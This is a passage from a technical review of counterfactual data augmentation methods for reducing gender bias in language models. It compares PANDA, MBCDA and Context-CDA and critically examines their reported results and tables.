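People can also write the counterfactuals themselves. Qian and colleagues paid 524 crowdworkers over five months to rewrite texts such as Wikipedia articles, books and film reviews. Their dataset, PANDA, has 98,583 pairs. About 70% change gender, and the rest change race or age. Unlike the word lists above, PANDA includes rewrites into non-binary or unspecified gender. Four of the researchers' experts checked 300 pairs and judged their quality relatively high.

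Qian and colleagues used the pairs to train a BART model with 406 million parameters, which they call the perturber. It takes a text, one word in it that refers to a person, and the new attribute, such as "man". It changes that word and everything else that refers to the same person. They compared the human rewrites of held-out texts with the output of the perturber and of two rule-based tools, AugLy and TextFlint. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, with 100 for identical texts. Edit distance here counts the words that would have to change to make the texts match.

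| Method | BLEU with human rewrite | Edit distance in words |
|---|---|---|
| Perturber | 86.7 | 5.20 |
| AugLy | 80.6 | 7.88 |
| TextFlint | 72.3 | 9.25 |

One of their examples is "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek before sliding in next to her". The perturber made the person giving the kiss a man and correctly left the friend a woman. AugLy changed every pronoun and produced "him friends cheek", while TextFlint changed nothing.

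The comparison probably favours the perturber somewhat. It was trained on data from the same crowdworkers who wrote the reference texts, so it could pick up their habits in punctuation and choice of names, which the rule-based tools could not. A part-of-speech tagger would also normally prevent errors like AugLy's "him friends cheek", and the comparison did not include Hall Maudslay and colleagues' method. Tokpo and Calders left the perturber out of their own tests because it aims to change one chosen person, whereas FairFlow tries to change everyone in the text. In one example they quote, the perturber changes Torii to Tara and "his men" to "her men", leaving "men" unchanged.

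Qian and colleagues mention that the human-written pairs also have faults, including typing errors and workers' differing assumptions about which names suggest which group. Like every other method here, the rewrites alter facts, turning Queen Victoria into a King Victor who never existed. The main obstacle is cost, since another language would need its own crowdworkers. Once trained, though, the perturber is cheap enough to use at scale, and they applied it to a 160-gigabyte corpus to pretrain a model called FairBERTa.

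A word list can still be the better choice when it covers the vocabulary well. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) rewrote 200 online comments to remove references to Islam, and three of them rated the results without knowing which method had produced each one. A list that substituted Christian terms produced a good counterfactual 84.5% of the time. LaMDA, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters, did so 62.3% of the time, mainly because it more often left some reference to Islam in place. Their rewrites were almost equally fluent. Polyjuice, a GPT-2 generator trained on pairs of naturally similar sentences, succeeded only 10.5% of the time. For comments about Judaism, sexuality and transgender people, the list and LaMDA performed about equally, although Fryer and colleagues tried the list on only 20 comments per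 topic. They did not test swaps between male and female, and LaMDA is now an old model. But their results suggest that how much a learned generator improves on a list depends heavily on how many of the relevant words the list contains.

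## The discriminator and the gender filter: stronger swaps at a cost in fluency

A generator trained on repaired pairs can still leave a person's gender unchanged or only partly changed. Tokpo and Calders's 2023 system, MBCDA (model-based counterfactual data augmentation), has two safeguards against this. A gender filter removes faulty examples from the generator's training pairs, and a discriminator, which predicts gender, adds a penalty to the generator's loss when the output still reads as the original gender. Tokpo and Calders trained the generator with and without each safeguard, which helps show whether pushing harder for a change of gender makes counterfactuals less fluent.

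### Where the filter and the discriminator act

The training text for MBCDA comes from Wikipedia. After the word swap and the repair, a BERT classifier predicts the gender of each counterfactual, and the program discards the pair if the prediction is still the original gender. This filter applies only to the training pairs, so if the finished generator returns a text unchanged, no later step removes it. For example, both the word swap and MBCDA returned the Jigsaw comment about "feminists" unchanged.

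The discriminator acts while the generator is learning. Tokpo and Calders first train it separately to predict gender and then freeze it, so that its weights stay fixed. For an original text $X$ and its counterfactual $Y$, with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_k$, the generator minimises

$$\mathrm{Loss} = \underbrace{-\sum_{t=1}^{k}\log P(y_t \mid Y_{<t}, X)}_{\text{generator loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{\big(-\log P(\bar{g} \mid \bar{z})\big)}_{\text{discriminator loss}}$$

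The generator loss is the same as FairFlow's, and it falls as the generator gives more probability to the counterfactual in the pair. In the discriminator loss, $\bar{g}$ is the new gender and $\bar{z}$ is the discriminator's internal summary of the output. An output adds 3.0 to this loss if the discriminator gives the new gender a probability of 0.05, 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and only 0.01 if it is 0.99. Almost all of the penalty therefore falls on outputs that the discriminator does not yet recognize as the new gender.

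The discriminator should matter most when a training pair is faulty. If every pair showed a complete change of gender, it would add little, because the generator loss would already reward the change. But in the pair where Laura becomes Anthony and "herself" stays, the generator loss rewards copying "herself", while the discriminator loss favours "himself". Tokpo and Calders therefore expect the discriminator to make the generator more robust to errors in the pairs.

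They also expect the discriminator to discourage words that don't fit their context, but it can only do this when the misfit involves gender. It would penalise "his Spinster of Science", because "spinster" is a feminine word in a text that should be masculine. When "his Bachelor of Science" becomes "her Spinster of Science", "spinster" is still wrong but matches the new gender, so the discriminator is unlikely to penalise it.

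### Getting a gradient past the words

Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss to calculate how a tiny change in each weight would alter it. The calculation requires every step between the weights and the loss to be smooth, but choosing a word is not a smooth step.

At each position, the generator produces logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and in the simplest case it writes the token with the highest score. Suppose a text should become masculine, and the scores are 2.0 for "she", 1.0 for "he" and 0 for "they". Raising "he" to 1.1 would be an improvement, but the generator would still write "she", and a discriminator that read the text would return the same loss. The gradient is therefore zero and doesn't reflect the improvement. The loss changes only when "he" overtakes "she", and it jumps at that point, so it has no gradient there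 either.

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, proposed a smooth substitute for this kind of choice. Prabhumoye, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2018), in *Style Transfer Through Back-Translation*, used a related one to rewrite sentences so that they seemed to come from an author of another gender or political party. Their classifier reads a set of probabilities in place of the chosen token:

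$$\hat{x}_t = \mathrm{softmax}(o_t/\tau)$$

Here $o_t$ stands for the logits and $\tau$ is the temperature. With $\tau = 1$, the update in the example raises the probability of "he" from 24.5% to 26.4%, which is enough to produce a gradient. Lowering $\tau$ during training concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, so the classifier's input comes to resemble real text. *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards* (2020) weights the classifier's word embeddings by these probabilities and passes their average to the classifier as if it were a single word.

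Tokpo and Calders found the softmax approach less effective for MBCDA, though they give no figures. They also considered feeding the generator's hidden states (its internal representations of the text) to the discriminator. Hidden states are smooth, but their meaning shifts whenever the generator's weights change, and a frozen discriminator cannot adapt to that shift.

Their solution is to train the discriminator on the logits themselves, so it never needs an approximation of finished text. Each logit always belongs to the same token, such as "she", however many times the logits are updated. The discriminator passes the logits at each position through a three-layer network, averages the results over the whole text to get $\bar{z}$, and predicts the gender from that average.

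This method also has weaknesses. The typical size of the logits can drift during training, even though each one keeps its meaning, so the frozen discriminator may receive inputs unlike those it was trained on. Its input includes the scores of tokens that the generator does not choose, so raising the score of "he" from 1.0 to 1.9 could lower the discriminator loss considerably even if the generator still chose "she". The discriminator reached 100% accuracy, which suggests that easy clues such as pronouns were enough. If so, it would do little to make the generator change rarer gendered words once the pronouns had changed.

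### Why a second objective moves the wording

The generator loss alone is lowest when the generator gives each word the probability with which it appears in that context in the training pairs. Adding a second loss shifts this optimum unless the most likely wording already satisfies the second loss.

A small invented example shows the size of the shift. At some position in a text that should become masculine, the training pairs have "person" 90% of the time and "man" 10%. Let $p$ be the probability that the generator gives to "man". Suppose that "person" leaves the discriminator undecided and "man" makes it certain, so that it gives the new gender a probability of $(1+p)/2$. With a weight $\lambda$ on the discriminator, the loss at this position is

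$$-0.9\log(1-p) - 0.1\log p - \lambda \log\frac{1+p}{2}$$

Without the discriminator ($\lambda = 0$), the minimum is at $p = 0.10$. It moves to 0.25 with $\lambda = 1$ and to about 0.71 with $\lambda = 5$. A generator that always writes the more likely word would still write "person" at $\lambda = 1$, but would write "man" at $\lambda = 5$. The text would then be more clearly masculine, but a language model with probabilities similar to those at $\lambda = 0$ would assign it a lower probability.

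*Text Style Transfer for Bias Mitigation using Masked Language Modeling* (Tokpo and Calders, 2022) reports the same effect in an earlier system, which rewrites Yelp reviews by women to look as if men had written them. The system masks words that signal the writer's gender and fills in replacements. In a simplified version, adding the loss from a gender classifier raised transfer accuracy from 41.0% to 84.2%, but also raised perplexity from 41.8 to 45.7. Without that loss, the model favored plausible words over words that changed the apparent gender. The added loss often made it replace words typical of women with "pistol", which changed the classifier's prediction but left the sentence with little meaning. Perplexity can understate this kind of damage, since it rose by only 9%.

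The training pairs give MBCDA some protection, because the generator loss would heavily penalize a stray "pistol". Systems without such pairs can fail badly. In *Plug and Play with Prompts* (2024), prompts trained against a discriminator soon produced less coherent text that fooled it. Another loss fixed this by keeping the output close to what the model would have written without the prompt. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer using Language Models as Discriminators*, replaced the classifier with a language model trained on text in the target style. The language model scores every word instead of only the whole sentence, so it shows which words are at fault.

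Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, describe an extreme case in somewhat newer models, though not one concerned with gender bias. They steered a text generator with a short list of numbers, adjusting them until the system's own classifiers predicted the desired attributes. The resulting text was repetitive or off topic, and its accuracy on independent classifiers was close to chance. A penalty that kept the numbers near those seen in training cut perplexity from about 130 to about 20 and raised accuracy from roughly 42.5%, the chance level, to 57.4% with GPT-2 and 52.8% with a small Llama model. Fluency and control can therefore improve together when a generator has broken down this badly.

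### Six versions of the generator

Tokpo and Calders trained six versions of MBCDA, leaving out different parts, and used each to rewrite the biographies and the Jigsaw comments. They then trained BERT classifiers on the resulting data to predict the type of job or the toxicity of the comment. Each cell below gives the figure for biographies, then the figure for comments. The last two rows show the results of directly using the word swap with matched names and of using the original text.

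| Generator's training pairs | Discriminator | Perplexity | Transfer accuracy (%) | TPRD | FPRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired and filtered | yes | 59.7 / 92.8 | 99.0 / 76.4 | 0.043 / 0.039 | 0.043 / 0.161 |
| Repaired and filtered | no | 59.2 / 84.2 | 98.5 / 75.2 | 0.052 / 0.099 | 0.045 / 0.161 |
| Repaired, not filtered | yes | 60.9 / 88.1 | 99.0 / 75.6 | 0.055 / 0.089 | 0.044 / 0.172 |
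| Repaired, not filtered | no | 54.7 / 80.3 | 98.6 / 74.9 | 0.054 / 0.047 | 0.047 / 0.145 |
| Raw word swaps | yes | 69.3 / 149.9 | 66.4 / 50.3 | 0.097 / 0.820 | 0.086 / 0.663 |
| Raw word swaps | no | 68.7 / 150.1 | 50.9 / 50.9 | 0.162 / 0.803 | 0.156 / 0.738 |
| No generator (word swap) | – | 59.8 / 109.5 | 98.7 / 75.7 | 0.045 / 0.021 | 0.050 / 0.126 |
| No augmentation | – | 56.6 / 100.8 | 0.0 / 21.3 | 0.105 / 0.940 | 0.107 / 0.937 |

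The full model, in the top row, hardly differs on biographies from the plain word swap. On comments it is clearly more fluent, but it leaves more bias on both measures.

The trade-off is clearest in the top two rows. Removing the discriminator lowers perplexity on the comments by about a tenth, from 92.8 to 84.2, but raises TPRD from 0.039 to 0.099. On biographies, perplexity and TPRD move in the same directions, but only by 0.6 and 0.009.

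The quality of the training pairs appears to matter far more than the discriminator. With the discriminator kept on, replacing the repaired and filtered pairs with raw word swaps raises perplexity on the comments by 57.1, over six times the discriminator's effect. It also raises TPRD by 0.781, thirteen times the discriminator's effect. Bad pairs worsen both fluency and debiasing, so there is no trade-off between the two here.

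### How well the trade-off holds up

The top two rows are one of six comparisons that isolate the discriminator, covering three kinds of pairs on each of two datasets. The next table shows how adding the discriminator changes the results.

| Training pairs | Dataset | Perplexity | Transfer accuracy (points) | TPRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired and filtered | Biographies | +0.6 | +0.5 | −0.009 |
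| Repaired and filtered | Comments | +8.6 | +1.2 | −0.060 |
| Repaired, not filtered | Biographies | +6.2 | +0.4 | +0.001 |
| Repaired, not filtered | Comments | +7.8 | +0.7 | +0.042 |
| Raw word swaps | Biographies | +0.6 | +15.4 | −0.065 |
| Raw word swaps | Comments | −0.3 | −0.7 | +0.017 |

Perplexity and transfer accuracy each rise in five of the six cases, but TPRD falls in only three. On the comments, adding the discriminator to unfiltered pairs nearly doubles TPRD, from 0.047 to 0.089. The evidence that the discriminator makes text less predictable is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes the final classifier fairer.

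Among the four versions with repaired pairs, TPRD on the comments is low with both safeguards (0.039) and with neither (0.047), but about twice as high with the filter alone (0.099) or the discriminator alone (0.089). Both safeguards push in the same direction, so it is hard to see why each would do harm alone but not together. Chance is a more likely explanation, since Tokpo and Calders report no repeated runs and a handful of comments can noticeably change the gap. Using both safeguards instead of neither is a poor trade-off, because it lowers TPRD by 0.008 but raises FPRD by 0.016 and perplexity on the comments by 12.5.

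The higher perplexity also has more than one possible explanation. The original comments score 100.8, so the text from every generator trained on repaired pairs is more predictable to GPT-2 than what people wrote. When the discriminator raises the score from 84.2 to 92.8, it brings the counterfactuals closer to the originals. It may have made the English worse, or the output may simply have kept more of the commenters' rough wording or contained more sentences that are unlikely because they contradict stereotypes. The study had no formal human evaluation, which could have settled the question.

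The filter also raises perplexity in three of its four comparisons, for example from 80.3 to 84.2 on the comments when the discriminator is off. This may be because BART had undone an unusual swap in some of the discarded pairs and restored the more predictable gender. The filter's effect on bias is as uneven as the discriminator's. It lowers TPRD on the comments from 0.089 to 0.039 when the discriminator is on, but raises it from 0.047 to 0.099 when the discriminator is off.

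The transfer accuracies may slightly overstate how well the filter works. Tokpo and Calders trained all their BERT gender classifiers on Bias in Bios, including the one in the filter and the one that scores the finished text. These two classifiers are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so a text that wrongly passes the filter may also get a good score.

The evidence for the discriminator is most consistent in the word embeddings. On the comments, the WEAT test compares how closely male and female words are associated with pleasant and unpleasant ones. The discriminator moves the effect size closer to zero in all three settings: from 0.069 to −0.015 with filtered pairs, from 0.128 to 0.031 with unfiltered pairs, and from 0.223 to 0.140 with raw swaps. The same is true for both of the other embedding sizes tested. On biographies with filtered pairs, however, the discriminator moves the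 effect size further from zero, from −0.078 to −0.108.

The other WEAT results for biographies are unusable. The values for unfiltered repaired pairs and for raw swaps are identical to six decimal places at all three embedding sizes when the discriminator is on, and they match each other again when it is off. These generators produced very different text (with the discriminator on, transfer accuracy was 99.0% for one and 66.4% for the other), so embeddings trained on their output could not agree so exactly. Someone probably copied the numbers into the wrong rows.

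### The generator that failed on raw swaps

The huge penalty for raw swaps seems to come from the generator trained on them, because the swaps themselves were good enough to remove most of the bias. When Tokpo and Calders skipped the generator and used the word swaps directly, TPRD on the comments was 0.021, lower than for any version of MBCDA. The generator's transfer accuracy of 50.3% is about halfway between the scores for unaltered comments and successful swaps, and its perplexity is 40 points higher than that of the word swaps.

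This failure did not recur when Tokpo and Calders again trained BART on raw swaps, without a discriminator, in 2024. Transfer accuracy on Jigsaw comments was 78.5%, compared with 50.9% for the same method a year earlier, and the resulting TPRD was 0.025, compared with 0.803. The two papers used different samples and scored perplexity with different models, so small differences between them mean little, but this one is very large. Something probably went wrong when they trained the 2023 generators on raw swaps. The repair also helped in the 2024 experiment, but much less.

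The 2023 comments may also have been an unusually severe test. Without augmentation, TPRD was 0.940, compared with 0.120 in 2024, so the classifier caught nearly all the toxic comments in one gender group and almost none in the other. The 2023 paper lists 2,595 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic comments about women, and 1,000 toxic and 3,000 non-toxic comments about men. These add up to 7,595, but the paper gives the total as 5,595, which is the sum of the toxic comments about women and the non-toxic comments about men. If the classifier was trained on those two groups alone, gender would have predicted toxicity perfectly, and a gap near 1 would be expected. This is a conjecture, but it would also help explain why so much bias remained after augmentation with a generator that often failed to change gender.

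On biographies, the discriminator seemed to compensate for bad pairs, as Tokpo and Calders had hoped. With raw swaps, it raised transfer accuracy from 50.9% to 66.4% and cut TPRD from 0.162 to 0.097, with almost no change in perplexity. This benefit did not extend to the comments, and on both datasets the underlying generator was too poor for practical use.

They also mention a tension that the figures do not measure. A generator has to learn from the pairs to handle words missing from the list, but the better it learns, the more of the pairs' faults it picks up. MBCDA correctly changed "Ms. Eddo-Lodge" to "Mr. Eddo-Lodge" where the word swap had left "Ms." in place, but in a few cases it repeated the word swap's ungrammatical patterns.

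### One weight, on or off

The MBCDA loss adds the generator loss and the discriminator term without weights, so the discriminator's relative influence depends on whether the generator loss is summed or averaged over tokens. As written, it is summed, so for a text of 60 tokens the discriminator contributes one term out of 61. Many software libraries average over tokens by default, and an implementation that did so would make the discriminator one term out of two.

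Other systems set the weight explicitly. Prabhumoye and colleagues multiplied their classifier's loss by 15. Tokpo and Calders (2022) gave the classifier 30% of the total weight when neutralising biased comments and 70% when disguising an author's gender. In *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (2019), Mir, Felbo and colleagues varied the weight in models that switch reviews between negative and positive. They trained one model at five weights between 0.01 and 5 and another at 1, 5 and 10. Their plots showed trade-offs between the strength of the change, the preservation of content and the naturalness of the text. They conclude that researchers should compare such models at specific points on these trade-off curves.

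MBCDA has only two data points, on and off. A weight of 0.1 might have achieved most of the reduction in bias with little loss of fluency, or a weight of 5 might have produced something like "pistol". Tokpo and Calders acknowledge that they did not study such settings in any depth. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* proposes that future work treat the balance between reducing bias and keeping text accurate as an adjustable parameter.

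Stronger control does not have to reduce fluency much. In *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026), a guided text generator scored above 0.95 for positive sentiment with minimal loss of fluency. It wrote text with a given sentiment, which leaves more freedom than changing gender in an existing text. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026) still describes balancing control and fluency as a fundamental challenge, and explores varying the strength of control during generation.

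The 2023 paper does not report task accuracy either, so it is unclear whether the classifier lost accuracy when the discriminator narrowed the gap. Tokpo and Calders left the discriminator out of FairFlow the following year, and TPRD still fell by more than half on both the biographies and the comments.

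## Filtering counterfactuals written by large language models

A word swap can turn a sentence about a woman into one about a man without adjusting the rest of the text to fit. Parihar and colleagues think this is why training on swapped text harms a model's language ability. Their method, Context-CDA, uses a larger language model to rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, so that it more closely resembles the text on which the smaller model being trained first learned. It then discards the rewrites for which the smaller model's uncertainty is highest.

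When a larger model rewrites a swapped sentence to make it sound natural, it may also change details to suit the new gender, such as turning perfume into cologne, and so keep the stereotype.

### From swapped sentence to training text

Context-CDA has five steps:

1. A program swaps the gendered words in a corpus of news commentary, using a word list.
2. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, rephrases each swapped sentence and adds context while trying to keep the meaning.
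3. The target model (the small model that the developer wants to debias) scores the rewrites for semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty defined below.
4. The program drops the 30% of rewrites with the highest scores.
5. The target model trains further on the rest.

In the second step, Llama adds context after the swap, so the added words appear only with the new gender. In ordinary two-sided augmentation, by contrast, every word that appears near "she" in one copy appears near "he" in the other. This difference does little harm if Llama adds the same sort of context for men and women, but Parihar and colleagues do not measure whether it does.

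### What the larger model can add

A model that adds context to a sentence has to invent some details. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, continued the opening of a dietitian's biography. The real dietitian took a master's degree at Stony Brook University. The model changed the university to Brigham Young University, called the dietitian "Dr. Rittenhouse" and credited her with several books. Llama-3-8B probably invents less, because it is much larger and has instructions to preserve the meaning.

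The rewrites may also be too complex for the target model to learn from, which is the main reason Parihar and colleagues give for filtering them.

The larger model's own gender bias is harder to deal with. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mix of human-written biographies and biographies the same model had generated. At every generated share they tested, from 5% to 50%, the model became more accurate at identifying men's professions and less accurate at identifying women's. Most of their prompts asked for biased text, so this result overstates what a developer would normally see. But on a hiring task, the widest disparities came from text generated with a neutral prompt that had no gender cues.

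Proskurina and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies from Bias in Bios, with equal numbers for each of 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies, each continuing the first 30 tokens of a real one, without asking it for bias, and trained it on the result. They repeated this for five rounds. As a control, they trained another copy repeatedly on the human text.

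To measure bias, they had the model choose between two professions for each biography, such as nurse and physician, and computed the difference in true positive rates between men and women for each profession. The gap below is the root mean square of these differences, in percentage points. MMLU is a general knowledge test, scored as percent correct.

| Further rounds of training | Gap, synthetic text | Gap, human text | MMLU, synthetic text | MMLU, human text |
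|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 12.6 | 42.0 | 40.3 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 11.3 | 39.5 | 38.2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 12.4 | 35.5 | 36.3 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 12.6 | 33.8 | 34.6 |
| 5 | 19.4 | – | 32.1 | – |

Among nurses, the model went from recognising women 9 points more often than men to 43 points more often. Among attorneys, the gap in favour of men grew from 21 points to 49. These gaps widened only with synthetic text, so repeated training can't be the cause. The loss of general knowledge was about the same with either kind of text. Perplexity on each round's own training text meanwhile fell from 16.1 to 10.6, so a developer who watched only that number would have thought training was going well.

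The gap grew less regularly in other versions of the experiment. When the model wrote biographies from three examples instead of continuing real ones, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and was back to 13.5 by the fifth. By then accuracy had dropped from 80.1% to 71.7%, so the narrower gap was hardly an improvement. When each round restarted from an earlier version of the model, the gap ended at about 18 or 19.

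Context-CDA generates text only once, so the first round is the relevant one. In that round, the gap rose from 13.2 to between 15.8 and 17.5, depending on the version. Llama-3-8B is a different and much larger generator, and it starts from sentences whose gender a program has already swapped, so I would not assume the effect is the same size in Context-CDA. But the increase is a reason to check the rewrites for bias before training on them.

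### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that ordinary entropy exaggerates a language model's uncertainty, because a model that hesitates between "Paris" and "It's Paris" is unsure only about the wording. They therefore add up the probabilities of all outputs $s$ that share a meaning $c$, given an input $x$, and compute the entropy over meanings:

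$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\log p(c \mid x)$$

Two outputs count as having the same meaning if each entails the other. A separate classifier checks this, and its results matched manual labels 92.7% of the time on one question-answering dataset and 95.5% on another.

The invented example below applies the measure to two swapped sentences. Its probabilities come from Kuhn and colleagues' example about the capital of France.

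| Swapped sentence | Possible rewrites, with probabilities | Probabilities of the meanings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is a nurse | He works as a nurse in a hospital (0.5); He is a hospital nurse (0.4); He is training to be a nurse (0.1) | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 |
| She is an engineer | She is an engineer in a car factory (0.5); She is an engineer who designs bridges (0.4); She is training to be an engineer (0.1) | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.94 |

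Ordinary entropy is 0.94 in both cases, since each sentence has three rewrites with the same probabilities. Semantic entropy is lower for the nurse because the first two rewrites mean the same thing:

$$-(0.9\log 0.9 + 0.1\log 0.1) \approx 0.33$$

The filter would drop the engineer example first. That seems right here, because the car factory and the bridges are both invented details and are inconsistent across the rewrites.

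If every rewrite had put the engineer in a car factory, the detail would still be invented, but the entropy would be close to zero and the filter would keep the sentence. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) state in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that the measure finds arbitrary errors and does not help when a model is consistently wrong. Gender bias is a consistent error, so if Llama usually made male nurses senior and female nurses caring, the rewrites would agree with one another and pass the filter. The filter also does not check that the gender has changed, as the gender filter in MBCDA does, or test grammar and context directly, as a related method called GC-CDA does.

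Nobody can list every possible rewrite, so in practice Parihar and colleagues sample several and use an estimate from Kuhn and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) \approx -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i=1}^{|C|}\log p(C_i \mid x)$$

Here $|C|$ is the number of samples and $C_i$ is the meaning of sample $i$. Llama supplies the samples and the target model scores them. Parihar and colleagues don't explain how BERT, which fills in missing words rather than writing sentences from left to right, assigns a probability to a whole rewrite.

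Length is also a problem. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer texts tend to have lower probabilities and score higher in this formula. Kuhn and colleagues correct for length in some of their experiments, but the formula in Context-CDA does not. If the program didn't either, the filter would tend to drop long rewrites, which have the most added context. Longer rewrites also contain more separate claims, so two of them are less likely to entail each other. Farquhar and colleagues had to break biographies into single claims before they could apply the measure to them.

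Semantic entropy is good at separating wrong answers from right ones, the task it was designed for. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, it scored 0.79 on average, against 0.69 for ordinary entropy (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). These scores don't measure how well it selects text that a small model can learn from.

### Results for BERT and GPT-2

Parihar and colleagues tested the target models on StereoSet and on CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. The CrowS-Pairs score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher likelihood to the more stereotyped sentence, so 50 is again balanced.

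| Model | Training | SS | LMS | ICAT | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.96 | 58.01 |
| BERT | CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 56.71 | 54.96 |
| BERT | Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 66.48 | 53.43 |
| GPT-2 | None | 63.17 | 77.46 | 57.04 | 51.52 |
| GPT-2 | CDA | 57.34 | 69.61 | 59.39 | 50.01 |
| GPT-2 | Context-CDA | 56.13 | 75.25 | 66.01 | 50.76 |

Plain CDA lowered BERT's language modelling score by 11.5 points and GPT-2's by 7.9. Context-CDA lowered them by only 1.2 and 2.2 points, avoiding about nine tenths of the loss in BERT and seven tenths in GPT-2. The abstract's claim that the method mitigates bias "without sacrificing language modeling performance" is slightly too strong, because both scores still fell a little.

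The gain in debiasing over plain CDA is much less certain. On BERT, the stereotype scores differ by 0.8 points, or at most about 16 of StereoSet's roughly 2,000 gender items. On GPT-2, plain CDA has the better CrowS-Pairs score, though both scores are close to 50 and oscillated during training. Most of BERT's original bias also remains, since its stereotype score moved only 2.2 of the 10 points needed to remove it.

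Parihar and colleagues also tried DistilBERT (a compressed BERT), T5 (a text-to-text model from Google) and Llama-3.2-1B, and report that Context-CDA gave better language modelling and ICAT scores than plain CDA on all of them. This advantage mostly disappeared when models were fine-tuned further to make decisions. On Bias in Bios and a test of logical inference, Context-CDA left about as much gender bias as plain CDA in both BERT and GPT-2. It left less on a test of sentence similarity, but only with BERT. BERT was more accurate with Context-CDA than with plain CDA on one question-answering task, and equally or slightly more accurate on two others.

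They also looked at which gendered words GPT-2 ranked as most likely to come next in StereoSet sentences. The untreated model's top 20 most often contained 7 male words and 13 female ones. Either kind of augmentation changed this to 8 and 12. On these counts, female words outnumbered male ones even before augmentation, though the paper describes the change as less skew towards male words.

It is also unclear which part of Context-CDA is responsible for its results. The published comparisons do not include rewriting without a filter, or a filter applied to plain swaps. They also omit training on Llama's rewrites of unswapped sentences, which would show how much of the language modelling score comes from better prose alone.

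### How much to filter

Parihar and colleagues chose the 30% threshold after comparing it with 20% and 40% on BERT and GPT-2. Dropping only 20% kept more of the noisy rewrites, and BERT's language modelling score was slightly lower and its CrowS-Pairs score slightly further from balance than at 30%. Dropping 40% reduced bias faster at first, but they argue that it removes too many useful, detailed counterfactuals and leaves the small model with fewer kinds of gendered sentence to learn from.

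They call 30% the best balance but acknowledge that BERT's stereotype score was higher at 30% than they expected from the other plots. They also chose the threshold on the same two benchmarks they report results on, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new data. The comparison gives only a rough idea of where to set the threshold, because it has three settings and no unfiltered run.

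The filter may also remove the wrong sentences, and those that contradict a stereotype may be most at risk, as with ELECTRA in the repair step. Parihar and colleagues concede that the filter may discard valuable complex examples, but they do not report what was in the 30% they dropped or whether it contained more sentences about one gender.

### Borrowed rows in the comparison

Two of the other debiasing methods in the paper's results table, Self-Debias and SentenceDebias, score higher than Context-CDA on ICAT with both BERT and GPT-2. Self-Debias lowers the probability of biased words while the model generates text, and SentenceDebias removes a gender direction from the model's sentence representations. Their figures match those in Meade and colleagues' survey to two decimal places, but some are under the wrong name. Each cell below gives the stereotype score and then the language modelling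 score.

| Model | Method | In Parihar and colleagues | In Meade and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 59.95 / 79.87 | 60.28 / 84.17 |
| BERT | Self-Debias | 59.34 / 84.20 | 59.34 / 84.09 |
| BERT | SentenceDebias | 59.37 / 84.09 | 59.37 / 84.20 |
| GPT-2 | None | 63.17 / 77.46 | 62.65 / 91.01 |
| GPT-2 | Self-Debias | 56.05 / 87.43 | 60.84 / 89.07 |
| GPT-2 | SentenceDebias | 60.84 / 89.07 | 56.05 / 87.43 |

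For GPT-2, the two rows are swapped. For BERT, only the language modelling scores are swapped, and the difference is trivial. Separately, the table wrongly gives the ICAT for GPT-2 with Self-Debias as 73.18, when the two scores it is calculated from imply 76.85.

The untreated models' language modelling scores differ between the borrowed rows and the new ones, by 4.3 points for BERT and 13.6 for GPT-2. Something in the two test procedures must differ, so the two sets of rows are not comparable. Measured from the untreated score in the same set of rows, GPT-2 lost 3.6 points with SentenceDebias and 2.2 with Context-CDA, although its final score is much higher with SentenceDebias (87.43 against 75.25).

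Plain CDA also did much less damage in Meade and colleagues' survey, where it lowered BERT's score by 1.1 points and GPT-2's by 0.7. Context-CDA may be repairing damage that gentler training would have avoided.

The remaining rows add little. MABEL, which trains BERT further on sentence pairs in which one implies the other, has a stereotype score of 47.28 but a language modelling score of 51.65, close to chance, much like the nullspace projection result. A version of GPT-2 debiased on Wikipedia text also beats Context-CDA on ICAT, 72.08 to 66.01. Its stereotype score is 60.40, and its language modelling score is 91.01, the same as that of Meade and colleagues' untreated GPT-2.

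### Keeping the counterfactuals that matter for fairness

A developer can also filter by how much each counterfactual is likely to reduce bias. Zayed, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet*, do this for classifiers that detect sexist or toxic text. Their gender equity (GE) score compares the classifier's outputs for an original text $s$ and its counterfactual $\tilde{s}$:

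$$\mathrm{GE}(s) = \lVert f(s) - f(\tilde{s}) \rVert_2$$

Here $f$ gives the logits, the raw scores for each class. If the logits are (1.2, −0.8) for the original and (0.9, −0.4) for the counterfactual, the differences are 0.3 and −0.4, and the GE score is 0.5. A high score means that the classifier's output depends on gender, so the counterfactual, which has the same label as the original, is useful for training the classifier. A text without gendered words scores zero.

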